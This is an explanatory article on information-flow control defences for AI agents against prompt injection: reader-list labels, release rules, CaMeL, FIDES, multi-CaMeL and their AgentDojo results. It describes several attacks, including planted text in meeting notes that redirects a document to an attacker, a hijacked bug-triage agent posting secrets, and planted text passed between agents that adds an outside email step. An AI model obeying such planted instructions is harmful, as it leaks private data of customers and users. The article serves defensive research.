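A rule against sending untrusted, confidential data outside the company would stop the 200-record email. It would also stop every reply containing a customer's own record, because those replies have the same label.

A list of permitted readers can separate the two. Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result:

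readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If staff and Ana may read Ana's record, and staff and Ben may read Ben's, then only staff may read an email containing both. The software allows an email only if every recipient is a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ readers(email)

### The release rule for a customer's own record

A search reads the entire customer list, so under the strict rule only staff could receive the result. The company has to write one exception itself, a release rule that lets a single returned record also go to the customer it describes, at the address on file. Security researchers call this declassification, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as a policy-authorised release of restricted data.

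| Email | Who may read everything in it | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reply | Staff and that customer | That customer | Send |
| Colleague summary | Staff and that customer | A member of staff | Send |
| 200-record email | Staff only | An outsider | Refuse |

The agent's account is authorised to use the email tool in all three cases, but the software refuses the last email because the outsider may not read the data. Surapani and colleagues describe a separate graph for each check, one tracing who delegated authority to whom and the other tracing where content came from. A tool call should have to pass both checks.

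The release rule also blocks an email that sends one customer's record to the wrong outside recipient, which the DLP rule that counted telephone numbers would have allowed. It lets the agent answer a new enquirer's general question if the agent hasn't used any customer data, whereas a list of approved recipients would block the reply.

The trust label matters when the recipient isn't on the list of readers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a sample policy for Teams messages that could work for email too:

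- If nothing untrusted has influenced the request, send the message.
- Otherwise, send it if every recipient may already read the content.
- Otherwise, ask a person.

Under this policy, an employee could have the agent send a customer's record to the customer's accountant. If a stranger asked for the same thing through the form, the request would go to a person. The two emails could be identical, so a content rule couldn't distinguish them, but the trust label would. The policy would also let an employee send all 200 records to a competitor, so the company would still need ordinary DLP for its own staff.

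The same labels can prevent an honest mistake. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read the combined result, so the agent can't send it to Marco by itself.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

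*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind, introduces CaMeL. CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools. Only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside text.

The DeepMind team found a gap in this design, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text that an attacker planted in the notes can't change the assistant's plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

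CaMeL closes this gap by tracking each value. For the sales agent, it could work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the company's standing instructions and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the form, extracts an order number, fetches the matching record, drafts a reply and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
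3. The quarantined model reads the form and returns the order number in a fixed format. It also drafts the reply.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they are closer to Denning's classes than to Hardy's references.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call.

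A stranger's request for 200 customers' records can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the form. Planted text might still change the order number or the wording of the draft. If it made the agent fetch Ben's record, the reader check would stop the agent from sending it to Ana.

### FIDES: tracking labels as the agent works

CaMeL has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one action at a time, like an ordinary agent:

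1. Each tool returns its results with labels, which can differ from field to field.
2. If a result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents. The software fills in the value and keeps its label.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask an isolated model that has no tools. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label.
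5. The software checks the labels before each tool call. If it blocks the call, it tells the model, which can try something else.

Costa and colleagues also label data by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text to influence an action but block free text from doing so.

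In the published design of FIDES, code outside the language model compares the labels with the policy and stops calls that violate it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this by saying that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising email or paying a bill, and about 35 attack goals. Researchers plant text in the data that tools return, then count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

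Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The completion rates below come from runs without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks in separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

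The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly, including three for FIDES with label checks. The label checks stopped the attacks even without the rest of FIDES, and 21 attacks got through when FIDES ran with the checks off. Hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks while the checks were on.

The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both had label checks. Averaged across the four areas, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, against 84% for the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16%. The paper's figure of a 6.3% loss against an unprotected agent is for o1 with the checks turned off.

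*LACUNA* (2026), a paper on a later design, reproduces CaMeL's 2025 results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of 949 attack trials succeeded, and CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three of the areas but only 1.4% in travel. With o4-mini, one of 949 attack trials succeeded, and completion ranged from 62.5% to 81.4%, with 74.3% in travel. These completion rates appear to come from runs under attack, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. The difference between the two models in travel suggests that how many tasks an agent can complete under this design depends heavily on how well the model plans.

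### Extending CaMeL to teams of agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, and that protection can fail when the agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained planted text.

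The coordinating agent correctly treated the database results as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planner read the planted text and added a step to email an outside address.

The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The data travels with its labels, and the receiving agent's planner never reads its contents.

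Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attack trials for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too easy to resist to show how much a defence adds to the strongest models, although attackers who adapt their wording still succeed against such models.

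On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent cut completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than a further point. Stronger models have reduced the loss in completion since 2025 but haven't eliminated it.

These tests ran without any rules about who may read what. They showed that planted text couldn't add a step to the plan, but they didn't measure how well a reader list would protect customer records.

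*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. The software maps the program's possible paths and checks each one against rules, such as a ban on messages to untrusted recipients. If a path breaks a rule, the software gives the planner an example of the failure so that the planner can write a better program. This avoids starting tasks that the runtime check would later stop. However, the map simplifies loops, so the software can reject a safe program.

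### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but users have to turn it on and it covers only some tools. Neither announcement mentions Copilot Studio, so a company's agent there may not have this protection.

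Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts public bug reports. A planted instruction leads it to read a file of secrets and try to post the contents as a comment. The software allows the agent to read the file but then marks the conversation as private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

The May release has three levels of secrecy: public, private and user identity. Those levels alone can't express the release rule for customers, because an email tool that accepted private data would accept one record or 200. The company would need reader lists, which Microsoft demonstrates with a separate open-source gateway between agents and their tools.

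### When labels spread too far

Labels become stricter each time data is combined, and nothing loosens them automatically. If the sales agent answered Ana and then Ben in the same conversation, only staff would be allowed to read anything it wrote afterwards, so Ben would get no answer. Researchers call this label creep. Label creep also explains why the ordinary agent's Slack score fell from 93.3% to 20.0% with label checks on, since reading one untrusted message could stop it from acting for the rest of the task.

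*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to vary the number of agents, their connections and their tools. The arrangement strongly affected how far labels spread, but no arrangement fully prevented the loss of useful work. The paper concludes that systems also need ways to remove labels from data.

The sales agent's company can avoid much of the problem by starting a new run for each enquiry, but this creates a risk if the agent keeps notes. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run, so the agent could read a note about Ana's account the next day with no restriction on it. *MemLineage* proposes storing the label with the note.

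Labelling each item separately also limits how far restrictions spread, but it is less safe. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a single label for a whole session can't miss a restriction but is impractical for an interactive agent. When each item has its own label, an attacker who blurs the boundary between two sources may cause an item to be labelled too permissively.

Another remedy, cited by Costa and colleagues, is to estimate which messages influenced an answer, then regenerate the answer from those messages alone. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels but, after a block, searches for a permitted way to finish the task.

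Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, uses a separate model to check whether an outgoing message reveals anything from the protected records, so an agent that has read confidential data can still send an unrelated message. In their tests, FlowSeal kept leaks of individual items to between 0% and 3.3% and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best alternative. However, its guarantee holds only if that model judges correctly, so a company that adopted it for the sales agent would again be relying partly on a model's judgement. The tests also excluded prompt injection.

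### Wrong labels and the work of writing rules

Software that works as designed will still enforce a wrong label. Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the customer-list tool were left unlabelled, the 200-record email would pass the secrecy check. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That stricter default would be much safer for an agent that reads a public form.

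A label can also be too broad. A company might label its whole customer database "trusted", but the database may also hold strangers' form submissions, as it did in ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. The company would have to label the free-text fields as untrusted even if its own staff maintained the rest of the record.

The FIDES tests didn't measure this kind of error. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels already fitted the attacks. A company can't know which fields future attackers will use. The researchers accept that labels may be unavailable or inexact, and suggest inferring them. For example, an email's sender and recipients can be treated as the people allowed to read it, although someone may have shared the message more widely.

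Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, along with the risk that users tire of approval requests. Willison, who welcomed the design, was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. For each tool, Microsoft's gateway needs a description of the output, a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and a policy.

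Microsoft replies that software can fill in some of this from existing tool descriptions. A tool that only reads data inside the company might always be allowed, while one that contacts the open web might accept only public inputs. Such defaults would reduce routine work, but they can't establish that Ana, but not Ben, may receive Ana's record.

Unusual releases need narrower rules. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a single-use approval tied to one exact message, one recipient and the versions of the data behind the message. An employee could approve sending Ana's record to her accountant this way. The agent couldn't then reuse the approval for a different record or address, even if it followed instructions in planted text.

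### Tasks that need private data and outside text

Some useful tasks require an agent to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks this way. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as making a payment. Their system, FIDES, often blocks these tasks, which they describe as intended because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. A user who wanted the bill paid would have to pay it another way.

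The designers address this by letting through only a choice from a short, fixed list, such as the type of enquiry, which limits the agent to requests on that list. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well it works.

Planted text could also make the reply misleading, because a model has to read both the form and the record to write a helpful one. The reader check would let a misleading reply through, because Ana is allowed to read her own data. Requiring every input to be trusted would prevent this, but it would also rule out any reply based on what the customer wrote.

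The recipient check also has to cover images and links. Microsoft suggests treating any web address outside an approved list as a public channel. The agent then couldn't put Ana's record in an image's address, as PromptArmor did with download links in its attack on Copilot Cowork.

### What an agent's actions reveal

An agent can disclose a fact without copying any data. Suppose a stranger enters an order number and the sales agent replies either "We have written to the address on file" or "We can't find that order". Neither sentence contains a customer record, but the choice between them reveals whether the order exists. Someone who submitted 1,000 numbers could learn up to 1,000 such facts.

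FIDES isn't guaranteed to prevent this, because it enforces what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a message but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. A stronger guarantee, noninterference, would cover both. They argue that it would be too restrictive, because after reading something confidential the agent could use hardly any tool whose use is visible to outsiders. For example, the sales agent couldn't look up an order and then answer the customer.

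Shim and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this kind. Their attacker put true and false details about a person on a shared page and asked an agent to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but the entries it left revealed which details were true. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items when a language model checked for privacy violations, and none with FlowSeal.

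False data can also steer an agent along a path that its plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) studies this in agents that operate a computer through its screen and have plans with many fallback steps. An attacker who alters what the agent sees can control which of those steps it takes, without adding new ones. The paper proposes cross-checking what the agent sees, which makes the attack harder but leaves the alternative paths in place.

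The sales agent's order-number leak is easy to fix. The agent can show everyone the same message, "If we find your order, we will write to the address on file", and send any details only to that address.
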